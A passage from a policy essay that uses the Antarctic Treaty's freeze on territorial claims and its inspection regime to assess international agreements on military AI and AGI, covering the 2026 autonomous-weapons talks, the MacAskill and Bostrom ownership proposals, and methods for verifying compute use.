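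*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) is a set of papers for Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, and the RAND Corporation. Its editors report broad agreement among the contributors that traditional arms control suits artificial general intelligence badly. Two contributors, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, make the fullest argument for this view, placing AI in a "dead zone" for arms control.

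Inspections are difficult when a technology's civilian and military forms look alike and the technology is part of many other systems. Inspectors have to look closely to tell the two forms apart, and a close look exposes secrets unrelated to the agreement. Warships and military aircraft don't pose this problem because inspectors can recognise them from outside. Nuclear technology is dual-use, but its uses are narrow and it has its own facilities, so an inspector at a nuclear power plant learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft. Inspecting an AI model might expose its algorithms, its training data and the ways a government uses it. Vaynman and Volpe therefore reject proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites.

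They expect AI to make other technologies harder to classify. An autonomous warship needs no crew quarters, so it could look like a cargo vessel. Drones that monitor crops could switch to reconnaissance with small changes, and a drug-discovery model could help design a pathogen with no visible change at the laboratory.

Their alternative is an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would agree to make military AI recognisable. Weapons might have to run on separate hardware and isolated networks, or contain technical markers that civilian systems lack. They cite long-range missiles and space rockets as a precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union deployed both in the same way in the 1960s. By the 1970s anyone could tell them apart, because both countries had moved missiles into hardened underground silos to survive an attack, while civilian space agencies kept large liquid-fuelled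 rockets above ground to lift heavier payloads. In their account, companies would join to win government contracts and avoid exclusion from valuable markets.

The precedent is weaker than it looks. Armed forces put missiles in silos to protect them, and the benefit to arms control was a side effect. Now they have reason to avoid a separate military version of AI, because commercial AI is good and cheap, and a separate version would cost more and probably lag behind. A cartel would make a later limit easier to check, but it would not limit anything by itself. Even with a cartel, the armed forces in Iran would have been free to use Maven exactly as they did.

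### A ban on particular weapons

A narrower treaty could ban certain weapons without restricting other military uses of AI. The main candidates are autonomous weapons, which UN guidance defines as systems that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. States could ban all of them, or ban only those that attack people and require human control over the rest.

Breaches would be easier to define than under a general ban, but not always easier to detect. Two drones may differ only in a software setting that determines whether a person has to approve a strike. Wreckage would seldom show which setting was on. A record of approvals might, but the accused state would hold it. A ban on a physical type of weapon, such as a drone with no radio link for receiving approval, would be easier to check, though it would miss drones that have a link but do not use it.

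Governments have discussed such rules for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties and five protocols on particular kinds of weapon. The CCW also works by consensus. In late October 2026, the prospects for agreement looked fairly good. Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru had circulated a plan for fifteen days of negotiation in each of the next two years, ending with a draft protocol. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution that Løvold took as evidence of broad support for international controls.

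The parties met in Geneva from 16 November. On the first day, Russia blocked the agenda, and Le Poidevin (2026), in *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons*, reported that the US and Russia were likely to resist binding negotiations. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text then changed. A clear majority had backed talks on a binding protocol, but by Thursday evening the main parts of the proposal were in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. On Friday the "protocol" became a "framework protocol", which few delegates could explain, and later an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two on Saturday morning, the draft still contained a promise to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to both phrases. An hour and a half later, "elaborate"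 had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

The conference did not mandate a treaty. It gave a group of government experts 2027 and 2028 to elaborate an instrument, and put off deciding whether it will be legally binding. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that humanitarian law already covers these weapons. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil, Mexico and New Zealand, led the push for a binding protocol. The campaign Stop Killer Robots counts 98 supporters in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* (2026), but JURIST describes the 98 as supporting a binding instrument or open to negotiating one.

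The Swiss president of the conference called the result a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate, and Foulkes (2026), in *Killer robots*, reported warnings from humanitarian groups that military AI is advancing far faster than diplomacy. Supporters could take the issue to the UN General Assembly, where a two-thirds majority would be enough, but Garcia points out that the major military powers might then stay out.

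The Antarctic negotiators worked under a rule at least as strict as the one in Geneva, since all twelve signatories had to ratify the treaty before it took effect. Agreement was easier because the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted the ban. In Geneva, the United States and Russia were the two main opponents of a ban, and both have armed forces that expect to use the weapons it would cover.

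### A ban on building dangerous systems

Article V suggests a different sort of rule, one that bans an activity whatever its purpose. An AI equivalent would ban anyone, whether an army or a company, from building systems above some level of danger. The draft ban on superintelligence, covered in a later section, is a rule of this type.

Such a rule avoids the worst problem of a ban on military use, which is having to separate military from civilian AI, because both would be illegal above the line. It also comes closest to the situation of 1959, since nobody has built superintelligence and so no army would have to hand over a weapon. But American planners in the 1950s expected little economic return from Antarctica, while the states and companies best placed to build superintelligence expect enormous gains.

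A ban on dangerous AI would be harder to define than a ban on nuclear explosions, which are single events that instruments can detect from far away. Danger in an AI system is a matter of degree, and developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, when somebody could already copy the weights. An AI treaty would therefore probably need a proxy that others can measure before training, and the usual suggestion is the amount of training compute.

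A common rule of thumb is that training a model takes about six calculations per learned value for each token, or fragment of text, in the training data. A model with a trillion values and 20 trillion tokens would need about 1.2 × 10^26 calculations. A data centre with 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 calculations a second and in use 40% of the time, would finish in about 35 days. An outsider who knew the number and type of chips could work out the largest training run the site could have completed in a given period. If a treaty set its limit below that figure, inspectors would have a reason to ask how the chips had been used.

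This shows only what is possible at a site, since the same chips can train a model or serve customers. A developer can also divide a training run between several sites. The proxy becomes outdated too, because better methods produce an equally capable model with less compute, so the parties would have to lower the limit as research advanced. Article V's ban on nuclear explosions has never needed that kind of revision, because what counts as a nuclear explosion does not change as technology improves.

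Vaynman and Volpe would also object that AI lacks the choke points that make some technologies controllable. They cite the success of the Chinese developer DeepSeek despite American restrictions on chip exports. That is good evidence against using export controls to hold back another country, but weaker evidence against an agreement that both countries had joined, given how few companies make the leading chips. Their worry about secrecy is a stronger objection, since a state would still have to let others learn something about what its largest data centres are doing.

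### A side issue or a first step

If a ban on military use is so hard to check and a ban on dangerous systems so hard to agree on, governments may settle for something smaller. David Manheim, a policy researcher who works on catastrophic risks, argued in 2026 that most proposed AI treaties are already of this kind, citing the Antarctic Treaty as an example. It was the first treaty to deal with nuclear weapons, but all it did about them was keep tests and waste out of Antarctica. Manheim puts any AI treaty that does something other than prevent future systems from causing a global catastrophe in the same class. He does not consider such treaties a bad idea. He thinks the world needs a ban on autonomous weapons, for example, but not if pursuing it further delays work on preventing such a catastrophe.

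This description of the Antarctic Treaty leaves out the ban on military bases and the right of inspection. Manheim is right about nuclear danger, though. The treaty kept warheads off a continent where nobody had put any, which did not reduce the number pointed at cities. Sixteen months after it entered into force, the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over missiles in Cuba.

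James Fearon's paper in the Kreps and colleagues collection supports the argument on different grounds. Fearon doubts that artificial general intelligence would let one nuclear power disarm another, and sees a greater threat in individuals and small groups who could use it to make biological, chemical or radiological weapons. A promise by armed forces to keep AI peaceful would do nothing to stop them.

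The best reply is that a limited agreement can give rivals practice in keeping agreements, and Manheim's own account of nuclear history partly supports this. The Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put atomic energy under international control, addressed the central danger directly and failed. Progress came later and in pieces, with a partial test ban in 1963, the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 and the first limits on strategic arms in 1972. The Antarctic Treaty preceded all three agreements, and later treaties applied its bans elsewhere. Manheim accepts that an AI agreement may also need several treaties, but he asks for a shared goal at the start. In his view, the nuclear powers had such a goal and the negotiators of the recent pandemic treaty did not.

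Garcia gives modest support to the same reply. More than fifty states have endorsed a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI, and Garcia thinks such voluntary principles can help build consensus, though countries face no penalty for ignoring them. Vaynman and Volpe add a more specific mechanism, in which early commitments make later cheating harder. Iran accepted inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty before it began to hide nuclear work, which made the work considerably harder to hide.

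None of this proves that the Antarctic Treaty caused the agreements that followed. The two superpowers had other reasons to limit nuclear tests and missiles, including the Cuban missile crisis. Time is also a problem for the step-by-step approach. Manheim notes that nuclear weapons spread and improved over two decades, slowly enough for restraint to take hold, and AI is developing much faster.

A first agreement would be most useful if it made states practise what a stronger one would require. Declaring large data centres or giving notice of major training runs would do that, even if the first agreement limited neither. A protocol on autonomous weapons could save many lives, but its inspectors would learn about drones and gain little experience that would help anyone check a limit on training.

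## Suspending claims of ownership

Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty leaves territorial claims as they stood in 1961 and prevents countries from strengthening them through anything they do while the treaty is in force. The negotiators needed this provision because they disagreed about who owned the land the stations stood on, so admitting another country's inspectors could have been taken as accepting that country's right to be there. A government that let foreign inspectors into its data centres might have a milder form of this worry, and would also worry about secrets.

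### Article IV, clause by clause

The first paragraph of Article IV lists what a state does not give up by signing. Clause (a) covers claims already made, which protected the seven claimant states. Clause (b) covers "any basis of claim", meaning exploration or other past activity that could support a later claim. It protected the United States and the Soviet Union. Clause (c) covers each state's view of the others' claims, so the United States can keep rejecting all seven and Britain can keep rejecting Argentina's.

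Under the second paragraph of Article IV, nothing that anyone does while the treaty is in force can be a basis for "asserting, supporting or denying" a claim to territory in Antarctica, or create sovereign rights there. No state may make a new claim or enlarge an old one during that time.

Before Article IV, a state's conduct could strengthen or weaken its claim to territory. Rothwell explains in *Polar territorial and maritime sovereignty in the twenty-first century* that discovery gives a state only an incomplete title, which it must perfect by later acts that show an intention to govern. In a 1933 case about Greenland, the Permanent Court of International Justice accepted that very little activity could be enough in thinly settled country if no other state had a better claim. Under these rules, a weather station or a post office was evidence of title, and a government that ignored a rival's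 station risked weakening its own case. Article IV removed this reason for building stations.

The freeze on claims began when the treaty entered into force, not when the states signed it. Hayton (1960), in *The Antarctic Settlement of 1959*, pointed out that a gentleman's agreement had prevented political gains during the International Geophysical Year but lapsed when the year ended. Activity in Antarctica counted in full towards a claim from 1 January 1959 until the treaty entered into force almost thirty months later.

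### Why Australia and the United States could both sign

Australia claims about 42% of the continent, and the Soviet Union had put its stations in that sector. Clause (a) let Australia keep its claim. Under the second paragraph, the Soviet stations could not create a title to the land while the treaty lasted, however long they stayed. *Law and treaty*, published by the Australian government's Antarctic Division, still credits the treaty system with safeguarding Australia's sovereignty there. In return, Australia gave up most of its practical authority over foreigners in the sector, and any chance of strengthening its title through further activity.

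The United States wanted access to the whole continent without conceding that any of it belonged to someone else. A policy paper in the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1955–1957* had favoured a formal American claim, partly to strengthen the country's position against a Soviet claim. Australia, New Zealand and Britain were encouraging the United States to take the unclaimed sector. According to Hayton, they did so because most of the claims are wedges that run from the coast to the South Pole, and by taking a wedge the United States would have tacitly accepted the principle behind the other claims.

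Article IV let the United States keep its explorers' record as a possible basis for a claim while still rejecting the existing claims. It could also keep its station at the South Pole, where six of the seven claims meet, without anyone's permission. In return, it could not make a claim while the treaty was in force.

The Soviet Union was in much the same position. Ambassador Daniels discussed the remaining differences with the Russians over lunch at their embassy. In the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation, Soviet Embassy, Washington, May 11, 1959*, he blamed an earlier disagreement over the draft article on a misunderstanding and described the Russians as "obviously impressed with the similarity of our two positions".

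Scully, in *Development of the Antarctic Treaty System*, calls this the "bifocal approach", because claimants and non-claimants can each find their own position in the same words. The parties have been careful to keep judges from ruling on it. When they accepted compulsory settlement of some disputes in the 1991 environmental protocol, they excluded matters relating to Article IV.

### How the freeze made inspection possible

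Inspecting a place involves exercising some authority over it, but under Article IV an inspection is not evidence of who owns the land. Without that article, the Soviet Union would have had good reason to refuse an Australian inspector at a Soviet station in the Australian sector, because admitting the inspector might look like accepting Australian rule. Australia would have had the opposite worry about its own stations, because an American inspecting one without Australian permission might suggest that the station was not on Australian soil.

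Under Article VIII, only an inspector's own country has jurisdiction over what he or she does on the job. This is "without prejudice" to the parties' positions on jurisdiction over everyone else. Hayton noted that if people from two countries' teams fought in a sector claimed by a third, it was not clear what part the claimant would have. In such disputes, the treaty requires the states concerned to consult immediately.

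The U.S. State Department had made signing conditional on both inspection and the freeze on claims. At their lunch, the Soviet ambassador told Daniels that he expected no major difficulties over inspection.

### Restraint by the claimants

Article IV works only as long as claimants refrain from using the powers they claim. Whaling tested this restraint. A 1999 Australian law bans whaling in a sanctuary that includes the waters off Australia's Antarctic territory, and it applies to foreigners. According to Rothwell, no Australian government agency tried to enforce it against Japanese whalers. In 2004 a charity, Humane Society International, sued the Japanese company that ran the hunt, and in 2008 the Federal Court of Australia ordered the company to stop, but it carried on whaling. Gillian Triggs, an Australian lawyer writing in the same volume as Scully, calls the case a "salutary warning"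 about what unilateral assertions of jurisdiction could do to the treaty system.

A dispute over the seabed went more smoothly. In 2004 Australia sent a UN commission data on the continental shelf off its Antarctic territory, and asked it to take no action on the data for the time being. Six states responded on the Antarctic part, including Japan, which said it recognised no claims there. The states restated their positions and nothing changed, which is how Article IV is meant to work. The whaling case was more awkward because a private group had sued a private company, so the two governments could not settle it by keeping quiet.

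### Three kinds of claim to AI

No state has claimed a sector of AI, so anyone who wants to copy Article IV must first decide what would count as a claim. It could be a legal position, physical control of chips and data centres, or a lead in capability.

Governments do hold conflicting legal positions on AI. When an American company runs a data centre in the Gulf, the host state has jurisdiction over the site, while the United States may still claim a say over the chips under its export rules. The company owns the model weights, and authors elsewhere may be arguing in court that it had no right to train on their books. Any of them might fear that an inspection would weaken their case. A clause modelled on Articles IV and VIII could read:

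> Nothing in this agreement, and no inspection under it, shall affect any party's position on jurisdiction over a site or on rights in the hardware, data or model weights found there, or count as evidence for or against that position.

Suppose American inspectors visited a Chinese data centre and found chips that American export rules should have kept out of China. Under this clause, the United States could not use the visit to prove a violation, and letting the inspectors in would not mean that China accepted the rules. Both governments might think this a fair exchange for knowing what the other has. The clause would probably need national laws behind it to keep the findings out of private lawsuits. Inspectors would also remember any trade secrets they saw, a problem that the design of the inspection would have to address.

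Such a clause would be most useful in Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the leading chips. China claims the island and the government in Taipei rejects the claim, so any plan to count chips as they leave the factories would raise the question of whose permission inspectors needed. The Antarctic Treaty's negotiators faced a very similar problem in 1959, and the clause could let inspectors start counting without anyone ruling on Taiwan's status.

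Data centres generally stand on undisputed land, and who physically controls them is already settled, so a treaty would have no legal dispute to suspend. Copying Article IV's ban on enlarged claims would mean forbidding countries to build more data centres, but Article IV never limited building. By Rothwell's figures, the American base at McMurdo holds up to 1,100 people in summer. New Zealand, which claims the land, can tolerate the base because it has no legal effect on that claim. But a country with more chips has more computing power, whatever legal effect the parties agree to give them.

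A lead in capability is even harder to freeze. If the parties declared that no system trained under the agreement gives its maker rights over other countries, the maker would still have the system and staff who knew how to build the next one. In Antarctica, research was separable from ownership, so a Soviet glaciologist could study the ice in the Australian sector for years without bringing the Soviet Union closer to owning it. In AI, research is how a country gets ahead. A freeze that let research continue would leave the race unchanged, and one that stopped research would be a moratorium, which is a much more demanding agreement.

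The Antarctic device could still remove one incentive to race. If governments expect a future treaty to set compute quotas in proportion to what each country already has, they have a reason to build as much as possible beforehand. A promise that nothing built after a certain date will count towards a quota would remove that reason, much as Article IV stopped new stations from counting towards a claim. The date would have to be early, because developers could do a lot in an interval like the thirty months Hayton described. Countries would also still have other, probably much stronger, reasons to build.

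### Owners that are not states

The treaty's obligations fall on states, which suited a continent where governments ran the stations. They reach private people indirectly, because each party must give notice of expeditions by its nationals and of any that set out from its territory. In AI, companies own most of the data centres and the weights of the leading models. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, observed that no international organisation was running a frontier AI project, and that no national government was publicly known to be running one.

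Governments can bind companies through national law, so private ownership does not rule out a treaty, but the owners would have something to lose. Australia could accept being unable to enforce its claim because the land earned it almost nothing. A company that kept legal title to its model but could not run or sell it would lose nearly everything it valued. The company would also want protection from its own government, which might use an inspection treaty as a step towards taking control. To prevent that, it could go to court or move assets abroad.

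A clause like Article IV could therefore remove some legal obstacles to inspection, but it would leave advanced AI with its present owners. The philosophers William MacAskill and Nick Bostrom have each proposed a different arrangement. Both proposals concern AGI, which MacAskill defines strictly as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can.

### A joint project modelled on Intelsat

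MacAskill proposes in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) that a group of governments build AGI together. He models the project on Intelsat, a consortium of governments that built a global satellite communications network and gave members votes in proportion to their investment and use.

The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries important to chip production: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. MacAskill leaves out Taiwan to make China more likely to join later as an ordinary member. Members would need the project's approval for any training run above 10^27 calculations, roughly eight times the number needed to train the trillion-value model in the earlier example. The project would hire one or more companies to build the models and would own the results. Countries that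 stayed out but did no frontier training would get cheap access and a share of the equity, while those that raced to train frontier models would lose all AI-related trade.

The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the other founders would share 15%. Another 10% would go to all countries in good standing, and outside governments and companies could buy the remaining 23%. Votes would be proportional to equity, so the United States could decide ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, such as which values to train into the AI and when to deploy it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine).

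The founders' consent matters because companies can buy shares but get no votes. If companies bought the whole 23% and only voting shares counted, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5%, which is a two-thirds majority by itself. MacAskill's summary includes the founders' consent, but the draft treaty text in the appendix requires only two-thirds of the votes.

MacAskill supplements voting with safeguards in case the United States seizes the data centres once AGI exists. Half the computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If technically possible, the project would also encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could use them unless two-thirds agreed.

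The main argument for the project is that a developer with no close rival could stop for a few months at a dangerous moment without losing its lead. A coalition would also make it harder for one country's leader to use AGI to become a dictator. MacAskill acknowledges that the project could be slow and bureaucratic, that it would concentrate power more than regulated private companies do, and that its membership is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population". He supports it only tentatively.

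The plan looks more like the failed 1948 proposal for an Antarctic condominium, which left the Soviet Union out, than like the treaty. Unlike the Soviet Union then, China would be invited, but to a project in which it could never outvote the United States. Bostrom notes that the Soviet Union responded to the original Intelsat by building a rival network, Intersputnik.

### Shares for anyone who can buy them

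Bostrom would leave AGI to one or more companies and open their shares to investors worldwide. Foreign governments, including rivals of the United States, could buy shares, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. The host government would regulate the companies for safety but would promise not to nationalise them, tax them punitively or force foreigners to sell.

Much of this already exists, which is a large part of its appeal. Alphabet and Meta have public shareholders, and courts have long protected shareholders' rights. Nobody would first have to negotiate a treaty or fund a government project. Bostrom also expects rich and powerful investors to defend the companies against seizure because their own money would be at stake. A rival state with a share of the profits might feel slightly less need to race, though Bostrom admits this would not be enough to make it give up its own programme.

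Bostrom argues that open investment would also be fairer than an American government project, based on the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. Bostrom estimates that the coefficient for share ownership worldwide is 0.90 to 0.92. If the United States nationalised AGI and every American had an equal stake, it would be about 0.96, because 95.8% of humanity would have nothing. The gap is small, and the estimate for share ownership is a rough guess. That estimate also covers shares in general, whereas founders, employees and early investors hold much of the stock in AI companies. Bostrom accepts that people in poorer countries would have very little influence, but thinks they would have even less under most realistic alternatives.

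Security is a more serious difficulty. The host government could still keep the best systems for its own armed forces or forbid their export, and a foreign shareholder would then own part of something it could not use. Dividends would do little to compensate a state that expects another to have power over it. The promise not to nationalise is also least reliable when a company is close to AGI, because the company would then be extremely tempting to seize and a later government could repeal the law that protected it. MacAskill's plan at least gives other governments a say in what the project builds, whereas under Bostrom's they would depend mainly on shareholder votes and their own national laws.

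Bostrom proposes some of the same physical safeguards as MacAskill. A company could spread its data centres over several countries, which could seize those in their territory if the United States broke its word. The American sites could be built to shut down unless enough foreign governments kept sending them a coded signal. But those governments would have to know that the shutdown mechanism worked and that no large data centre lacked one. They could find that out only by going inside the data centres.

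## Inspecting each other's sites

MacAskill's kill switches and Bostrom's coded signals would both depend on foreign inspectors getting into data centres. In 1959, Article VII of the Antarctic Treaty gave inspectors that kind of access to every station in Antarctica, 28 years before the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to inspections of missile sites on their own territory.

### How Article VII works

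Any Consultative Party can appoint inspectors, whom the treaty calls observers. They must be its own nationals, and it must give their names to the other Consultative Parties. The treaty gives them "complete freedom of access at any time" to the whole of Antarctica. They can enter stations, examine equipment, and board ships and aircraft where they load or unload cargo or people. Consultative Parties can also observe any area from the air.

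A state needs neither evidence of a breach nor permission from the host or the other parties before it inspects. The article does not cover ships at sea, however, and a country without a vote cannot send inspectors, though it must open its own stations to them.

Article VII also requires each party to tell the others in advance about the stations its nationals occupy, any military personnel or equipment it plans to bring to Antarctica, and its expeditions, including private ones that set out from its territory. Inspectors can then compare what a country declared with what they find. Their reports go to all the Consultative Parties.

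The treaty created no international inspectorate. In *Antarctic Monitoring Tools in Action*, written for the Washington think tank CSIS, former State Department official William Muntean explains that the United States insisted on the right to inspect alone. It had tried joint inspections with other countries during the Korean War and found them difficult. Other governments accepted national inspection partly because, under Article IV, a visit could not affect anyone's territorial claim.

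### The record since 1963

New Zealand carried out the first inspection in 1963, at two stations run by the United States, a close ally. The Americans followed in 1964 with a tour that included two Soviet stations. Secretary of State Dean Rusk told the team to remember that every country in Antarctica had been friendly and cooperative. The United States published the findings. Herman Phleger, who led the American delegation in 1959, had told the Senate that the inspections would also provide "practical experience" for later agreements on nuclear tests and disarmament.

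In *Transparency and the Importance of Mutual Assurance in the Antarctic Treaty System*, Press and McGee (2026) describe Article VII as a precedent that prepared the way for inspection in the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, where the right is weaker, and in the later treaties on intermediate-range missiles and chemical weapons. But the Soviet Union resisted inspections at home for decades, so the precedent worked slowly, if at all.

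The best count of inspections is in *Participación argentina en inspecciones antárticas* (2023) by the Argentine diplomat Conde Garrido, who used the Secretariat's database. From 1961 to 2021 the parties carried out 60 inspections, which included 335 visits to stations. The United States took part in 100 of those visits, Britain in 93 and Australia in 46. Six of the 29 Consultative Parties had never carried out an inspection: Bulgaria, Ecuador, India, Poland, Ukraine and Uruguay.

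Inspection has become less of a Cold War activity. According to CSIS, 12 countries carried out inspections during the treaty's first three decades and 22 did so during the next three. Russia and the United States carried out two joint inspections in 2012, and China inspected alone in 1990 and 2015. Joint inspections became more common because countries can share the cost of ships and aircraft.

Muntean (2026) reports in *The United States Staying the Course in Antarctica* that the latest American inspection took place in January 2026, when a team arrived unannounced at Australian, Chinese, Indian and Russian stations in the Larsemann Hills of East Antarctica. It was the first American inspection in six years. The treaty parties "welcomed" the inspection report at their meeting in Hiroshima in May, according to the *Host Country Communiqué* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, 2026). The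 right of access still worked even though relations among these four countries and the United States were poor on many other subjects.

### The chance that a station gets a visit

The Australian Antarctic Division's *Australia conducts treaty inspection of Antarctic stations* counts 76 stations belonging to 30 nations. At the average rate since 1961, inspectors make about 56 station visits in ten years (335 ÷ 6). If each visit went to a station chosen at random, a given station would have about a 52% chance of at least one inspection in a decade (1 − (75/76)^56).

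Inspections are spread unevenly. The six most inspected stations are all in the South Shetland Islands, which are among the easiest parts of Antarctica to reach. Russia's Bellingshausen station has had 15 inspections, an average of 2.5 a decade, which gives it about a 92% chance of at least one inspection in any ten years (1 − e^−2.5). For a remote station inspected once in 60 years, the chance is about 15%. Because of this unevenness, a typical station's chance is below 52%.

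The parties know about the gaps. The Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting's *Report of the Intersessional Contact Group on Inspections in Antarctica* (2017) listed dozens of sites that nobody had inspected since 1998. Some were small summer camps, but others were year-round stations, including Russia's Mirny, last inspected in 1994, and Argentina's Belgrano II, last inspected in 1982. Several governments cited the cost of ships and aircraft as an obstacle, and some also cited a lack of inspectors who spoke the hosts' language.

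Antarctic stations each receive an inspection visit about once every 14 years on average. By comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at some 1,300 facilities, or more than two per facility. Infrequent visits can still deter the building of a base or a missile silo, because either takes years to build and remains in place afterwards. But a developer can train an AI model between two such visits and leave no evidence of it in the building.

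### What inspectors found, and what followed

The American inspection that Muntean led in 2020 shows how a visit works. In December 2019 the United States gave the other parties the inspectors' names but not their destinations. About 36 hours before arriving at the first station, the team notified the three stations it would inspect, which belonged to South Korea, Italy and China. It did not tell New Zealand, which claims the area. Notifying a station is a courtesy, and Press and McGee say most stations receive some warning for safety reasons.

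The inspectors had full access to all three stations and found no weapons, military equipment or explosives. Military personnel were working at the Italian and South Korean stations, which Article I allows if their work is peaceful. China was still building its station, and the inspectors urged it to submit the required final environmental assessment, which it did in October 2021.

That same season, four Australian inspectors visited six stations, according to the Australian Antarctic Division's *Australian Antarctic Treaty Inspections 2020*. Four of the stations had never been inspected, and inspectors had last visited a fifth in 1983. The Australians had full access and found that all six complied with the treaty.

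These results are good evidence that nobody was running a military base at the places the inspectors saw, but much weaker evidence about dual-use equipment such as satellite dishes. The official guide, the Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting's *Antarctic Inspection Checklists*, includes firearms and military equipment, but most visits last less than a day, and inspectors now spend much of that time on fuel tanks, sewage and waste.

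Nobody can force a country to act on an inspection report. The inspecting party sends a draft to the host, which can reply, and the report then goes to the other parties and onto the Secretariat's website. In 2014 nine countries led by Britain reviewed ten years of reports and asked the parties to act on recurring problems, such as missing fire alarms. The editorial *Failing to learn from inspections* (2015) reports that some parties objected that making a host report on its response would infringe its sovereignty, and that the parties all agreed on little beyond a searchable archive.

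The duty to give advance notice has a worse record than the inspections. Since 2012 the parties have been supposed to file their information in a shared online system, but in 2023 only 10 of the 29 Consultative Parties had filed a report for each of the previous ten years. China filed none between 2017 and 2022, and almost no party reported on military personnel and equipment. In Hiroshima the parties adopted a resolution urging one another to "redouble efforts". AI inspectors would depend even more on declarations, because they would need to know which data centres exist before choosing which to visit, so somebody would have to pursue governments that did not file.

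### National inspectors or an international body

The Antarctic Treaty relies on inspectors from its parties, and an AI agreement could do the same or create an international organisation to carry out inspections. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, a June 2026 Uppsala University analysis by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. Bilateral treaties used the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time and institutional inspectors, who work for an international organisation, 4.9% of the time. Multilateral treaties used institutional inspectors 47.4% of the time.

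The percentages seem to count mechanisms rather than treaties, since no share of 33 or fewer treaties comes to 4.9%. A detailed treaty therefore affects them more than a short one. Even so, more than half of the multilateral mechanisms did not use institutional inspectors, so Antarctica is less unusual in this respect than it may seem.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues attribute the pattern to the difficulty of coordination. Two countries can inspect each other, but 29 parties make 812 possible pairs of inspector and host (29 × 28). A neutral body can draw up a single schedule, and its reports are harder for a government accused of cheating to dismiss as political. They conclude that a multilateral AI treaty needs its own inspectorate, which they would model on the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The OPCW has about 100 inspectors and long experience with private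 industry.

Their design has three layers:

- A global monitoring network would collect data on electricity grids and chip exports, patterns in the use of cloud computing, and readings that operators agreed to share.
- Inspectors would make routine visits to the largest sites, and would visit others after an anomaly in the data or at a state's request.
- Some anomalies in computing would trigger a challenge inspection automatically, without any government having to make an accusation.

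The first layer is modelled on the organisation that prepares for a global ban on nuclear tests, whose monitoring system has 337 facilities. The third layer responds to a weakness in earlier treaties, where states rarely demanded a challenge inspection of a suspect that a great power was protecting.

Automatic triggers would be prone to false alarms. Seismic sensors detect explosions, which are rare and distinctive, but a jump in a data centre's power use usually has an innocent cause. If a network monitoring data centres checked 1,000 sites every week and raised a false alarm 1% of the time, it would produce 520 false alarms a year. Inspectors would need a simpler check, such as a request for records, before visiting a site. Readings that operators share voluntarily would also do little to expose an operator that wanted to cheat.

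Under the Antarctic Treaty, no majority or budget committee can stop the United States and China from inspecting each other's stations, an advantage that the Uppsala design gives up. Since most advanced AI comes from companies in those two countries, the core of an AI agreement would resemble a bilateral treaty, and each government would probably trust its own experts more than an international official. Other countries would have reason to want international inspectors, because these countries would share the risk without having their own inspectors at either country's sites. A workable treaty might therefore need both national and international inspectors, with national teams keeping a right to inspect that no international body could block.

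### What AI inspectors would check

Suppose an agreement required approval for any training run above 10^27 calculations, the threshold in MacAskill's plan. Inspectors would have to find the sites capable of such a run and then establish what the chips there had been used for.

Much of the search could happen from a distance. States already watch one another with satellites and other national technical means, the tools a government uses to observe others without their help. A large data centre gives off heat and has long halls, rows of cooling units and its own electrical substation. An analyst can estimate the site's power use from the cooling equipment and substation, and from that roughly how many chips it holds. Cold War treaties protected this kind of monitoring. The Uppsala researchers found ten clauses against interfering with national technical means and seven against concealment,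 all in bilateral treaties. They suggest a multilateral AI treaty should allow such monitoring too.

Chips could also be counted at the factory. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk for thirteen years and checked what left it, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Inspectors at the few factories that make or package leading AI chips could record each chip's serial number in a register and later check the chips in a data centre against it.

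Timed signals could help to prove where a chip is. A trusted computer would send the chip a coded challenge, and the chip would answer using a secret key built into its circuits. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes ten milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres of the computer. An owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer. The method would fail if somebody extracted the key and used it in another machine. It also cannot locate a chip that its owner has disconnected, although a missing reply would give inspectors a reason to visit.

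Inspectors would need logs to learn what the chips had computed. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips save occasional snapshots of the model weights during training and that the developer keep a record of the data and settings. Inspectors would choose a stretch between two snapshots, repeat that part of the training on a computer they trusted, and check whether the resulting weights matched. They would not need to repeat the whole run. If a developer had falsified 5% of the stretches, inspectors who repeated 50 at random would have about a 92% chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.95^50).

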